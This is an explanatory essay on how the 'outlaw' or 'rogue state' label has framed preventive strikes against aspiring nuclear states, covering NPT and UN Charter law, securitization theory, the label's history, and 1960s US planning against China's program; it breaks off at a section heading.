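# Outlaw-State Framing and Counterproliferation Strikes Against Aspiring Nuclear States

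## Outlaw states, preventive strikes and the rules on force

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that together they held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Since 1981 members of this group and their allies have bombed reactors, sabotaged centrifuges, killed scientists and invaded a country to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons. They have usually described the target as an outlaw state, meaning one that in the accuser's view has lost some of the ordinary protections of sovereignty through its conduct or character. (American officials have preferred the word "rogue" since the 1990s.) Yet Pakistan and North Korea both built the bomb in the same decades, and nobody bombed them. This record raises a question about equal treatment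 as well as safety, which is why a state should be attacked for seeking a weapon that nine others keep. The same question applies to proposals by some writers on AI policy for sabotage or strikes against projects to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks.

### The two classes of state in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Most of the law on who may have nuclear weapons is in one treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China had done so by then, and China had first tested a bomb only in 1964. Every other party counts as a non-nuclear-weapon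 state, even if it tests a device later. India, which exploded its first device in 1974, could therefore join only by giving up its weapons. The parties could in principle amend the definition, but only by a majority that includes all five nuclear-weapon states, so each of the five can block new admissions to its class.

The non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and not to seek help in making them. They must also accept international inspection of all the nuclear material in their peaceful programs. The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand weapons to anyone and not to help a non-nuclear-weapon state get them, but the treaty does not require them to open their own plants to inspectors. All parties, including the five, undertake to negotiate in good faith toward an early end to the arms race and toward disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline.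 More than half a century later, Kristensen and Korda counted roughly 130 more warheads in the world's military stockpiles in January 2026 than a year earlier.

Article IV of the treaty preserves every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy. This right is the source of most of the trouble, because a plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for a bomb. A government can therefore come fairly close to a weapon without breaking the rules.

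Four of the nine nuclear-armed states are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined in 1985 and announced in 2003 that it was leaving, under an article that lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. A state that never signed can build a bomb without violating the treaty, although even a hidden laboratory can put a signatory in violation. Iraq, Syria and Iran, the three countries whose nuclear sites Israel or the United States has bombed, had all signed.

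The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses declarations and inspections, called safeguards, to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its Board of Governors can find a state in noncompliance and report it to the UN Security Council. The NPT does not provide for force against a party that cheats, and its preamble recalls states' general duty to refrain from the threat or use of force.

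### Prevention, preemption and counterproliferation

Attacks on nuclear programs are usually preventive, though the governments that carry them out tend to call them preemptive. A preemptive strike is meant to stop an enemy attack that the striker believes is imminent, while a preventive strike is meant to remove a threat that may arise later. Israel's attack on Egypt's airfields in June 1967, with Egyptian troops massed near the border, is the standard example of preemption, although historians still argue about whether Egypt was going to attack. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive because Iraq had no bomb and the reactor was not yet running.

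Litwak (2002), in *The New Calculus of Pre-emption*, complained that American debate had conflated pre-emption with prevention. Robert Litwak had handled nonproliferation on the staff of the US National Security Council, and he was writing just after the Bush administration had made "pre-emption" against rogue states official doctrine. He used "pre-emption" only for military action when an adversary is about to use its weapons. Prevention included every means of keeping a state from getting such weapons, with force as the most extreme.

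Counterproliferation, in its narrow and more useful sense, means stopping or delaying a program by force, sabotage or killing, whereas nonproliferation works through treaties, inspections, export controls and diplomacy. When the Pentagon launched its Defense Counterproliferation Initiative in December 1993, many foreign governments took it as a warning of unilateral American strikes. Two months later the National Security Council issued an agreed definition so broad that it included diplomacy and arms control. Litwak recounts that European members of NATO kept avoiding the word because to them it still meant bombing.

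U.S. policy toward North Korea in 1994 included examples of both counterproliferation and nonproliferation. Defense Secretary William Perry asked for an updated plan to destroy key parts of the reactor site at Yongbyon from the air, which would have been counterproliferation. He and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that the North would very likely respond by attacking South Korea. The administration instead negotiated a freeze on the site in exchange for two reactors less suited to bomb-making, which was nonproliferation. Both approaches were preventive, since North Korea was not about to use a nuclear weapon.

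### The Charter and the Caroline test

The United Nations Charter of 1945 rests on the "sovereign equality" of the organization's members. Article 2(4) forbids them to threaten or use force against the territory or "political independence of any state", including non-members and states that break the rules. The General Assembly can expel a persistent violator on the Security Council's recommendation, but an expelled state keeps the protection of Article 2(4). The Charter's closest equivalent to an outlaw state is the "enemy state" of Article 53, a state that had fought a signatory in the Second World War. The General Assembly has since recognized that clause as obsolete.

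The Charter leaves two exceptions to the ban on force. One is authorization by the Security Council, which can determine under Article 39 that a threat to the peace exists and order military action under Article 42 if it considers sanctions inadequate. Such a decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The five permanent members are now the same states that the NPT recognizes as nuclear-weapon states. The Council can therefore authorize force against a country building its first bomb, but never against one of the five, and hardly ever against a country that one of them protects.

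The other exception is self-defense, an "inherent right" that Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs". Read strictly, that means an attack already under way. Most lawyers and many governments, including the American one, allow a little more, and they cite the *Caroline* incident as precedent. In December 1837 American sympathizers were using the steamboat *Caroline* to supply rebels against British rule in Canada. Canadian militiamen crossed to the American side at night, drove off the crew and set the ship on fire. In the correspondence that followed, the US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, insisted that such an act needed a necessity of self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation."

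Lawyers take two requirements from that sentence. The attack must be imminent, and force must be necessary, meaning that no peaceful course would stop the attack. A third requirement, proportionality, limits how much force the defender may use. In a report for the United Nations (2004), written after the Iraq invasion, a high-level panel restated the test in modern terms, saying that a threatened state may act first if the attack is imminent, nothing else would deflect it and the response is proportionate. The panel then raised the hard case of a threat that is real but not imminent, such as a hostile state acquiring the capability to make nuclear weapons.

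### Whether "imminent" can cover a weapon not yet built

The argument for stretching the word "imminent" starts from the speed of nuclear weapons. A missile can arrive within minutes of the order to launch, so a government that waits for clear signs of an attack may have no time to act on them. The U.S. State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), the legal adviser's defense of the war on Iran that began that February, goes further in a footnote. The adviser wrote that the last effective chance to protect a population from nuclear attack by "the Islamic Republic or other rogue regime" would come before the regime has the weapon. The memorandum does not depend on this claim, because the adviser expressly declined to rely on imminence and argued that the United States and Israel were already in an armed conflict with Iran. But the footnote's reasoning applies only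 to a "self-avowedly hostile actor" or a "rogue regime", not to everyone who builds a bomb, so it rests the case for force partly on the character of the state and less on the timing of the attack than the older argument did.

Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law at the University of Amsterdam, examined these arguments in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025). Supporters look for a record of hostile acts, an ability to attack within the reasonably foreseeable future, and a "last window of opportunity" to stop the attack. Gill objects that self-defense then becomes "virtually synonymous with preventive war". He sets no strict time limit, but he wants persuasive evidence that the adversary could soon launch a serious attack, has taken concrete steps toward one, and could be stopped only by force. Writing in June 2025, days after Israel and then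 the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites, he saw no public sign that Iran was preparing a nuclear attack, and the bombing had begun while negotiations were continuing. Other lawyers disagree. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* defends the Israeli strikes as a lawful response to an imminent attack.

Much of the dispute comes from confusing the time left before an enemy attacks with the time left before a strike on its nuclear program stops being practical, because the reactor contains fuel or the bomb material is in a tunnel. The *Caroline* test concerns only the first. Israel in 1981 was acting on the second, and even Litwak, who is careful with terms, called a threat imminent when a state is about to cross "an important technological threshold".

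The 2004 panel said that a government with good evidence should take its case to the Security Council, which can authorize preventive force. If the Council refuses, the panel argued, there will "by definition" be time to try persuasion, deterrence and containment. That answers a government worried about how soon it will be attacked. It is less help to one that may have years before any attack but only weeks before bombing would no longer work. The panel's better argument was about precedent: "Allowing one to so act is to allow all." If hostile intent plus a weapons program justifies a strike, India and Pakistan could each justify bombing the other by citing its record.

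Precedent also favors the narrow reading. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the Osirak raid in 1981. According to Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"*, the United States held then that "the military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" does not by itself justify defensive force. Gill searched the later cases for signs of a new right of "forcible counterproliferation" and found none. Few governments protested when Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, but Israel had kept the raid secret, Syria had its own reasons for saying little, and silence does not count as consent in law. The ban on force is also widely accepted as a peremptory norm, one that states cannot contract out of, so a new exception would need the agreement of nearly all of them. Gill does allow that other states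 might excuse an unlawful strike if negotiation was hopeless and the attacker used no more force than the emergency required.

States' open support for a strike is harder to discount than their silence. In 2025 the United States, Australia, Germany and France explicitly or implicitly supported Israel's claim of self-defense without explaining the legal basis for it. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, warned that such statements may normalize preventive force. For now, most legal opinion holds that a weapon not yet built is not an imminent attack. But customary law follows what states do and accept as lawful, and some powerful states are challenging that view.

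### Securitization and stigma

The law does not explain why a government's own ministers, voters or allies sometimes back a strike that most lawyers reject. Securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in 1998 in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, is one explanation. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), the three kept the old idea that security concerns survival but shifted attention to how people turn an issue into a matter of survival. The issue can be military, or it can concern the environment, the economy, a society's identity or its political order.

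The process has four parts:

- a speaker, usually someone with authority;
- a claim that something the audience values, such as the state or the nation, faces a threat to its survival;
- an audience that accepts the claim;
- an exceptional measure, one that the normal rules would not allow.

The third part takes the theory beyond the study of alarming speeches. A speaker who fails to persuade has made only a "securitizing move", as E-International Relations, an academic website, explains. A successful move changes what the speaker may do. The website's *Securitisation Theory* quotes the 1998 book's comparison with making a bet or naming a ship, where speaking is itself the act.

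Osirak fits the scheme, though imperfectly. Prime Minister Menachem Begin was the speaker, his claim was that a nuclear-armed Iraq under Saddam Hussein would threaten Israel's existence, and the measure was the air raid. It is less clear which audience counts. Begin's cabinet accepted the claim in secret before the raid. The Israeli public and foreign governments heard the case only after the reactor had been destroyed, and the Security Council rejected it. The theory leads one to expect persuasion before action, but in a covert strike most of it comes afterward. The theory also cannot settle whether a threat is real. Some securitized threats are real, and UN inspectors who went into Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War did find a large secret weapons program. The scholars who developed the theory were still wary of securitization, which they regarded as a failure to deal with a problem through ordinary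 politics.

A stigma is a mark of deviance that others attach to an actor and that changes how they may treat it. The sociologist Erving Goffman gave the word its modern use in 1963, writing about people, and scholars of international relations have since applied it to states. A state can be stigmatized without any court or inspector having found against it, and the stigma can outlast the dispute that produced it. Someone arguing for a strike would ordinarily have to show what the target is about to do. If the audience already regards the target as an outlaw, the speaker can point to the kind of state it is instead, and the audience may ask for less evidence.

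People can stigmatize an act, so that anyone who builds a certain weapon is deviant, or an actor, so that the weapon is intolerable only in certain hands. States seeking or holding nuclear weapons have not all faced the same stigma. Litwak observed that American administrations saw Israel, India and Pakistan as challenging an important norm without directly threatening the United States, and kept the word "rogue" for states they judged hostile. He added that the term "rogue state" has no standing in international law.

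## How the label "rogue state" was made and used

"Rogue state" is not a legal term, so its meaning has to come from the speeches and strategy papers in which American officials used it. Geaghan-Breiner (2022), in *A New World Order Imagined*, a history thesis at Columbia University, traces the word "rogue" to a sixteenth-century name for vagrants who begged while posing as poor scholars, and then to the nineteenth-century "rogue elephant", which lived apart from the herd and tended to be savage. The elephant is closer to what officials later meant, because people fear a rogue elephant for its temper, whether or not it has hurt anyone.

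### Outlaw states and backlash states

The term "outlaw state" came into use before "rogue state". President Reagan (1985) told the American Bar Association on 8 July, about a week after hijackers had freed 39 American hostages in Beirut, that five "outlaw states" were behind most terrorism against Americans. He named Iran, Libya, North Korea, Cuba and Nicaragua. He cited CIA evidence of Iranian involvement in 57 attacks in 1983 and evidence linking Libyan agents or surrogates to at least 25 incidents in 1984. He did not accuse the five of seeking nuclear weapons. He drew the legal conclusion that they were committing "acts of war" and that the victim of such acts may defend itself. Nine months later, after a bomb in a West Berlin discotheque killed American soldiers, he sent aircraft to bomb Libya.

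When Bill Clinton took office in 1993, the Soviet Union had collapsed, and his national security adviser, Anthony Lake, wanted a policy to replace containment. Lake's speech *From Containment to Enlargement* (1993) proposed enlarging the community of market democracies and dealing sternly with the "backlash states" that resisted, naming Iran and Iraq. His article *Confronting Backlash States* (1994) added Cuba, Libya and North Korea. Lake's list left out Nicaragua, which Reagan had named in his speech, because the Sandinistas had lost an election in 1990. It included Iraq, which Reagan had not named, because Iraq had since invaded Kuwait.

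Lake's criteria were broader than Reagan's. According to American Foreign Relations' encyclopedia article *Post–cold War Policy*, Lake held that the five states behaved aggressively, had growing ties with one another, and lived under coercive cliques that suppressed human rights and promoted radical ideologies. They also showed a "chronic inability to engage constructively with the outside world", and their siege mentality had led them to seek weapons of mass destruction. Weapons were now part of the definition, but as a symptom of the states' character. Lake's remedy was still fairly mild: he wanted to "neutralize, contain" and perhaps in time transform these states, mostly through sanctions and isolation.

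By 1995, the term "rogue states" had reached the preface of Clinton's *National Security Strategy*. Historians disagree about why it caught on. Geaghan-Breiner finds that Clinton's officials adopted it while attacking the Republicans who had just won Congress as "new isolationists", and she argues that it filled a gap in American national identity. She builds on Michael Klare, who in a 1995 book blamed a Pentagon that had lost its main enemy and needed another. MERIP's *The Rise and Fall of the Rogue Doctrine* (1998) argues that the supposed danger justified a budget for forces large enough to fight two wars the size of Desert Storm at once. Frakes's University of Virginia dissertation, *Rogue States*, starts earlier, following the idea from the first Reagan years to the aftermath of the Gulf War. His dating leaves more room to explain the label by the conduct of the states themselves. The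 Pentagon's need for an enemy does not show that the danger was imaginary, since Iraq had invaded Kuwait.

Secretary of State Madeleine Albright defined rogue states in the most sweeping terms in February 1998. Geaghan-Breiner recounts that she told students in Tennessee there were four kinds of state: those that understood and followed the rules, those in transition, failed states, and rogues, "whose very being involves being outside of" the international system. She said American policy was to isolate the rogues and then try to reform them. It is hard to see how a state can be reformed if its very being is the problem, and this tension persisted.

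### "States of concern" and the return of the rogue

Two years later, on 19 June 2000, Albright said in a radio interview that the United States now spoke of "states of concern" rather than "rogue states". The criteria hardly changed. According to the journal Disarmament Diplomacy, she cited support for terrorism, missile development and a "desire to disrupt the international system".

Her spokesman, Richard Boucher, explained the change that afternoon in the State Department's *Daily Press Briefing* (2000). He said the old category had "outlived its usefulness" because its members had begun to change in different ways: Iran was becoming more democratic, Libya was cooperating in part on terrorism, and North Korea had stopped testing long-range missiles. (Washington eased sanctions on North Korea the same day.) But he insisted that only the description had changed, not the policy. He would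 not say how many states of concern there were, and when a reporter asked whether Pakistan was one, he answered that he was not trying to create new categories.

Outsiders also disagreed on the number of rogue states. Mail & Guardian's *USA Drops "Rogue State" Classification* (2000) counted seven: Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, the same seven that the State Department then listed as sponsors of terrorism. Bowen (2000), in *Rogue States*, counted only the four usually meant by the term: Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. He thought dropping the term was overdue, and asked how far the American plan for a national missile defense had motivated the decision. Reporters had raised a similar point with Boucher, because the administration had justified that plan by the threat from rogue states. He replied that the threat did not depend on the label.

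The new phrase lasted about eight months. In February 2001, George W. Bush spoke of "rogue nations" again in his first address to Congress.

### The axis of evil and the strategy of 2002

In January 2002, four months after the September 11 attacks, Bush called North Korea, Iran and Iraq an "axis of evil" in his *Address Before a Joint Session of the Congress* (2002). He said North Korea was arming with missiles and weapons of mass destruction while its people starved, and that Iran was pursuing the same weapons and exporting terror under an unelected few. Iraq, he said, had plotted for over a decade to develop anthrax, nerve gas and nuclear weapons, and had used poison gas on its own citizens. He feared that such regimes might give weapons to terrorists.

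Bush conceded that some of the regimes had been "pretty quiet since September the 11th," but added, "we know their true nature." His argument rested on the character of the regimes, whereas Reagan's had rested on a count of attacks. Wagner's *Bush Labels North Korea, Iran, Iraq an 'Axis of Evil'* noted that the president gave no new information about what the three were doing. Within two days, the Carnegie Endowment's *Permanent War* (2002) objected that Bush had stretched a war on terrorism to cover states merely suspected of developing weapons.

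The administration set out the full doctrine that September, in chapter five of its *National Security Strategy*. The chapter listed five traits that rogue states share: they brutalize their own people and squander national wealth; break treaties and threaten their neighbors; are determined to get weapons of mass destruction; sponsor terrorism; and "hate the United States and everything for which it stands". The passage named only Iraq and North Korea and called the rest "other rogue regimes".

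The administration built a new argument on that list. It reasoned that deterrence had worked in the Cold War because the Soviet Union was cautious, but that the threat of retaliation was less likely to restrain leaders of rogue states, who gambled with their people's lives. It argued that these states would also strike without the visible mobilization that lawyers had treated as the sign of an imminent attack. It concluded that the United States had to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" and act even when it did not know where or when the enemy would attack.

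The case for striking early depends mostly on the claim that rogue leaders are hard to deter, which the 2002 National Security Strategy supports by describing their temperament. Iraq's record was less clear. Saddam Hussein had gassed Iranians and Kurds, who had little ability to retaliate in kind, but he did not use chemical weapons against the American-led coalition or Israel in the 1991 war. If Hussein could be deterred, the case for striking early was much weaker. Bush ordered the invasion of Iraq in March 2003.

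American officials still use the word "rogue". In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new missile shield and complained that policy had so far aimed only to stay ahead of "rogue-nation threats" and accidental launches. The State Department's legal adviser used "rogue regime" in the 2026 footnote on Iran. The footnote had no list of attributes like the one from 2002, and the nearest thing to a criterion was avowed hostility. Critics have also applied the word to the United States, its main user. In an April 2025 essay, the political scientist Michael Beckley called the country a "rogue superpower", and the Stimson Center's *A Free World That Works* draws on that essay.

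### States that fit the description and escaped the name

The encyclopedia article from American Foreign Relations reduces the 1990s criteria for a rogue state to four: pursuing weapons of mass destruction, supporting terrorism, severely abusing its citizens and stridently criticizing the United States. But officials applied them unevenly.

Cuba was on the list even though it did not meet the first criterion: Litwak pointed out that it had no program to build weapons of mass destruction. The encyclopedia article attributes its inclusion to the influence of Cuban American voters. *The Dilemmas of US Policy Toward "Rogue" States* (O'Sullivan, 2000) called its inclusion odd.

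Syria had chemical weapons, and Washington had listed it as a sponsor of terrorism since 1979. Reagan left it out of his speech, which he gave eight days after Syria's president, Hafez al-Assad, helped free the hostages in Beirut. Lake also left it out, which American Foreign Relations attributes to hopes that Syria would make peace with Israel. Iraq is an even better test, because Washington judged the same conduct differently at different times. By 1985 Iraq was using poison gas against Iran, but Reagan did not call it an outlaw. His administration had taken it off the terrorism list in 1982 and restored diplomatic relations in 1984. In 2002 the Bush administration cited the gassing of Iranians as evidence that Iraq was a rogue state.

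Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, backed armed groups in Kashmir, supported the Taliban until September 2001, and came under military rule in 1999. Its leading centrifuge engineer, A. Q. Khan, sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In his "axis of evil" speech, Bush listed Jaish-e-Mohammed, a group based in Pakistan, as part of a "terrorist underworld", and a few sentences later praised the "strong leadership" of Pakistan's military ruler, Pervez Musharraf. Pakistan met three of the four criteria at least in part, but did not meet the fourth, hostility to the United States.

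India and Israel, which also built the bomb, are weaker counterexamples. Neither came close to fitting the full description of a rogue state, so leaving them out shows only that a weapons program was never enough to earn the label. Michael Mandelbaum's *Lessons of the Next Nuclear War* (*Foreign Affairs*, 1995) openly sorted would-be nuclear states into three groups by their relations with Washington. Allies such as Germany and Japan needed continued guarantees. "Orphans" such as Pakistan, Israel and Ukraine felt threatened and had no protector, and he recommended diplomacy to settle the conflicts that made the bomb attractive to them. Rogues were openly hostile to the United States. Friendly monarchies received similar indulgence on democracy. *A Foreign Policy of Avoidance*, in *First Things*, observed that Lake's 1993 plan to spread democracy passed over the Persian Gulf and its oil-rich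 princes.

A defender of the label can reply that hostility is a good criterion, since a government has more reason to worry about an enemy's bomb than a friend's. That reasoning is sound as strategy, but it gives much less support to the claim that the target has broken rules that apply to everybody.

Political scientists have also tested the central claim of the 1990s, that rogue states were unusually aggressive. Caprioli and Trumbore (2005), in *Rhetoric versus Reality*, examined the states that American policymakers had consistently called rogues since 1980, along with others that had the characteristics said to make a state a rogue. As a group, these states were no more likely than others to get into militarized disputes, to start them or to use force first. Mitchell and Trumbore, in *Rogue states and territorial disputes*, scored states by how regularly they violated human rights norms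 and found that territorial claims were more likely where the scores were higher, by as much as 500 percent in some comparisons. The findings are compatible because states can claim territory without fighting for it. Neither study can settle what such states would do with nuclear weapons, and American pressure may have made some of them less aggressive than they would otherwise have been.

### Philosophers, lawyers and anthropologists on outlaw states

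John Rawls made the strongest philosophical case for having such a category. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he defined outlaw states as regimes that refuse to comply with a reasonable law among peoples and that treat their own interests as sufficient reason for war. He thought a state that gravely violates human rights may also face sanctions and, in extreme cases, intervention. He required states only to be decent, not liberal, and anti-American speeches would not count against a state. He also accepted nuclear inequality. He thought that while outlaw states exist, well-ordered peoples need to keep some nuclear weapons to hold them at bay and to stop them from getting and using such weapons. But he permitted war chiefly in self-defense, and he did not work out a case for preventive bombing.

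Great powers can be outlaw states under Rawls's test. His examples included early modern France, Spain and the Habsburgs, and he criticized the United States for helping to overthrow elected governments in Chile, Guatemala and Iran. He did not specify who should decide whether a state is an outlaw.

Gerry Simpson, an international lawyer, took up that gap in *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004). He divided sovereign equality into equal standing before the law, an equal say in making it, and an equal right to exist under a government of one's own choosing. Since 1815, he argued, the great powers have claimed a greater say in making law, as they do through the Security Council veto, a privilege he called "legalized hegemony". The states they regard as outlaws, meanwhile, have lost some of their right to exist under governments of their own choosing. The two inequalities depend on each other,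 because the states with special rights largely decide who has forfeited ordinary ones. The Non-Proliferation Treaty only partly fits his scheme, since it gives five states a privilege but doesn't make outlaws of the rest. A strike on a treaty member treats it as an outlaw, but that inequality comes from outside the treaty.

Litwak, in *Rogue States and U.S. Foreign Policy* (2000), focused more on whether the label worked than on whether it was fair. He argued that by grouping very different countries together and demonizing them, American leaders made it harder for themselves to adjust when one of those countries changed. For example, American Foreign Relations reports that the rogue designation made it harder for Clinton to respond when Iranians elected the reformist Mohammad Khatami in 1997. Members of Congress likewise attacked the 1994 nuclear deal with North Korea as close to appeasement.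 Litwak wanted a separate policy for each country, roughly the approach Boucher described in 2000.

In a 1999 article, *Nuclear Weapons and the Other in the Western Imagination*, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson asked why Westerners find some countries' nuclear weapons alarming and others' normal. He examined four common arguments about Third World states: that they are too poor for nuclear weapons, that deterrence between them would be unstable, that they lack the technical skill to keep weapons safe, and that their governments are too immature to be trusted. He applied each argument to the existing nuclear powers, citing evidence such as American accidents and near misses. His argument is a good answer to anyone who assumes that poor countries are reckless by nature, but a weaker answer to complaints about a particular ruler's record. It also does not explain very well which states were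 labeled rogue, since Pakistan was not, though it is as poor and non-Western as most of those that were.

Rebecca Adler-Nissen's *Stigma Management in International Relations* (2014) describes three ways a government can respond to being stigmatized. It can accept the stigma and try to live it down, as West Germany did after 1945. It can reject the charge but accept the norm it is accused of breaking, as Austria did in 2000, when other European Union members cut contacts over a far-right party in its government. Or it can take pride in the stigma and accuse the accuser, as Cuba has done with the United States. A label meant to shame a government into giving up its weapons may therefore help it rally its public.

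### Two readings for the cases to test

On one reading, officials use "outlaw state" as a short description of governments that attack neighbors, arm terrorists and cheat on treaties. A Hoover Institution essay supports this view on security grounds, arguing that links to terrorist cells make it hard to hold a guilty government to account in the usual way. On the other reading, the label creates permission to use force, because an audience that accepts it asks for less evidence. Supporters of the label have sometimes made this case themselves. The Washington Institute's *Classifying Evil* urged the Bush administration to keep the language and argued that its main advantage was mobilizing the public behind "coercive diplomacy or brute force".

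If the first reading is right, attackers should be able to produce specific evidence before a strike, and most of it should prove accurate afterward. States with similar records should get similar treatment, whoever their allies are. A state should also lose the label when its conduct changes. Libya supports the reading on this point, since it gave up its weapons programs in 2003 and Washington removed it from the terrorism list in 2006.

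The second reading is better supported when a government applies the label before it has evidence or keeps using it after the evidence is discredited, when it leaves allies with comparable programs alone, and above all when its leaders talk about a regime's nature because they lack proof of an imminent attack. Signs that this talk worked would also support the reading, such as legislators or allies accepting less proof than they would have demanded about another country. Secret operations are a useful check, because a government that says nothing cannot have been using the label to win over the public in advance, though the label may still have influenced the officials who approved the attack.

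Both readings could be partly true. A state's conduct could make it eligible for the label, and the label could then determine what other states may do about it. The label may also matter little, and governments may attack the programs they can reach without intolerable consequences. North Korea was on nearly every list from 1985 onward but kept its reactor. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo called China a "rogue actor" in 2020, and nobody took that as a step toward bombing China.

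## China in the 1960s and other programs that were not bombed

In the early 1960s, American officials talked about China much as later officials talked about rogue states, and they spent well over a year studying ways to destroy its nuclear plants. No one attacked the plants, and China tested a bomb in October 1964.

McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later dismissed White House discussions of stopping China's nuclear program as "talk, not serious planning or real intent." Declassified records contradict him. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) found that there were contingency plans for air attacks and sabotage, and that Bundy had led much of the effort. The title comes from a phrase officials used in 1963 for stopping the program before China could test a weapon.

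### How Kennedy's officials described China

The United States did not recognize Mao Zedong's government and dealt instead with Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists on Taiwan. American and Chinese troops had fought each other in Korea, and in 1951 the UN General Assembly had found that Beijing was engaged in aggression there. One adviser recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be "the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". In January 1963 Bundy told the director of the CIA that the president thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable". That August Kennedy spoke publicly of a "menacing situation". The columnist Stewart Alsop, who had access to Kennedy's circle, wrote of the "madness of Mao Tse-tung" and said that a "few rather small bangs" would solve the problem.

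Officials used this language before anyone in the government had thoroughly studied what a nuclear China would do, and nobody produced such a study during Kennedy's first two years. Mao had ordered the program in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait, and he wanted a modest arsenal. When the Americans stationed nuclear weapons on Taiwan in 1958, he took it as proof that he had been right.

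### Air attack, sabotage and the approach to Moscow

Kennedy preferred to work with the Soviet Union, which had quarreled with China and cut off nuclear aid to it. In January 1963 the diplomat Averell Harriman suggested to him that after a test ban treaty the two powers could together compel China to stop its nuclear work, "threatening to take out the facilities if necessary." Bundy raised the idea with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in May, but Dobrynin complained instead about an American plan to give West Germany and other allies a share in a NATO nuclear force. In July Kennedy had Harriman ask Nikita Khrushchev whether he would act against the Chinese program or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. He said the bomb would make China "more restrained", since the countries without one shouted the loudest.

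In April 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to force China to accept a test ban. The options ranged from propaganda to a naval blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, conventional bombing and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, who signed the covering memo, called overt force "unrealistic". He warned that China might sign the treaty under coercion and then break it, and that an attack could bring retaliation and a wider war. He thought the chances of success would be much better if Moscow cooperated.

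Secret action seemed to offer a way around these drawbacks. William Foster, the head of the arms control agency, remembered Kennedy musing about "an anonymous airplane" that could "take out the Chinese facilities". Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in his diary that the possibility of an "accidental drop" came up at a White House meeting on 21 June 1963. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) notes that the State Department's published record omits the passage. In September Chiang Kai-shek's son proposed sending Nationalist commandos. Kennedy asked whether planes could carry 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou, deep inside China, without being shot down. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed landing in Cuba two years earlier, but the CIA and the Nationalists agreed to study raids. In December the Joint Chiefs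 finished a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed so many sorties that they suggested looking at a nuclear attack as well.

Any attacker would have had poor intelligence about China's program. In the Office of the Historian's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963), the July intelligence estimate, analysts conceded that the gaps in their information "remain substantial". They assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they mistook a fuel plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. The bomb in fact used enriched uranium from Lanzhou, a plant that American officials thought was too small and far from finished. A commando raid that destroyed Baotou would not have stopped Lanzhou, which produced its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1964.

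### The State Department's case for living with the bomb

Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, studied what China could do with a few bombs. His first draft, in June 1963, ran to more than 200 pages. He reasoned that American weapons could reach China while Chinese weapons could not reach the United States. Any Chinese first use would invite devastating retaliation, so China would be very unlikely to use the bomb unless its territory was under serious attack. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) recounts that Johnson did not think even intercontinental missiles would remove this "basic asymmetry", and that he concluded that "present policies require no change". He expected political trouble because frightened neighbors might drift toward Beijing, but he thought American reassurance could handle that.

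In April 1964 Johnson finished a second study, on whether to attack. He saw benefits in attacking, because without a Chinese bomb India would have less reason to build one and Japan might not follow. But he found a serious defect in each method. An American air attack would take too many sorties. The United States had no agents in China who could carry out an attack, and the Nationalists could not bomb the sites without American help too obvious to hide. A hundred Nationalist saboteurs dropped by air could do great damage but could not destroy a plant completely. Even a successful attack would delay the program by perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground. China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and critics abroad would accuse Washington of racism for singling China out.

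Johnson also thought other governments might support an attack if China were openly flouting worldwide agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons. No such agreements existed in 1964, and he expected China to test a bomb before anyone could negotiate them. He recognized that the use of force would look like enforcement, and not just an attack on an enemy, only if there was already a rule to enforce.

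George Rathjens of the arms control agency criticized the study that December. He argued that Johnson had underrated the danger, since losing two or three great cities would hurt the United States far more than China, and had given too little weight to the effect on other countries considering the bomb. Bundy had also found a summary of Johnson's thinking too soothing. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* quotes Bundy's note, "I'm for this," on a memo about a possible strike. Burr and Richelson are more cautious about the note, which may have meant only that he wanted more analysis.

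### The decision of September 1964

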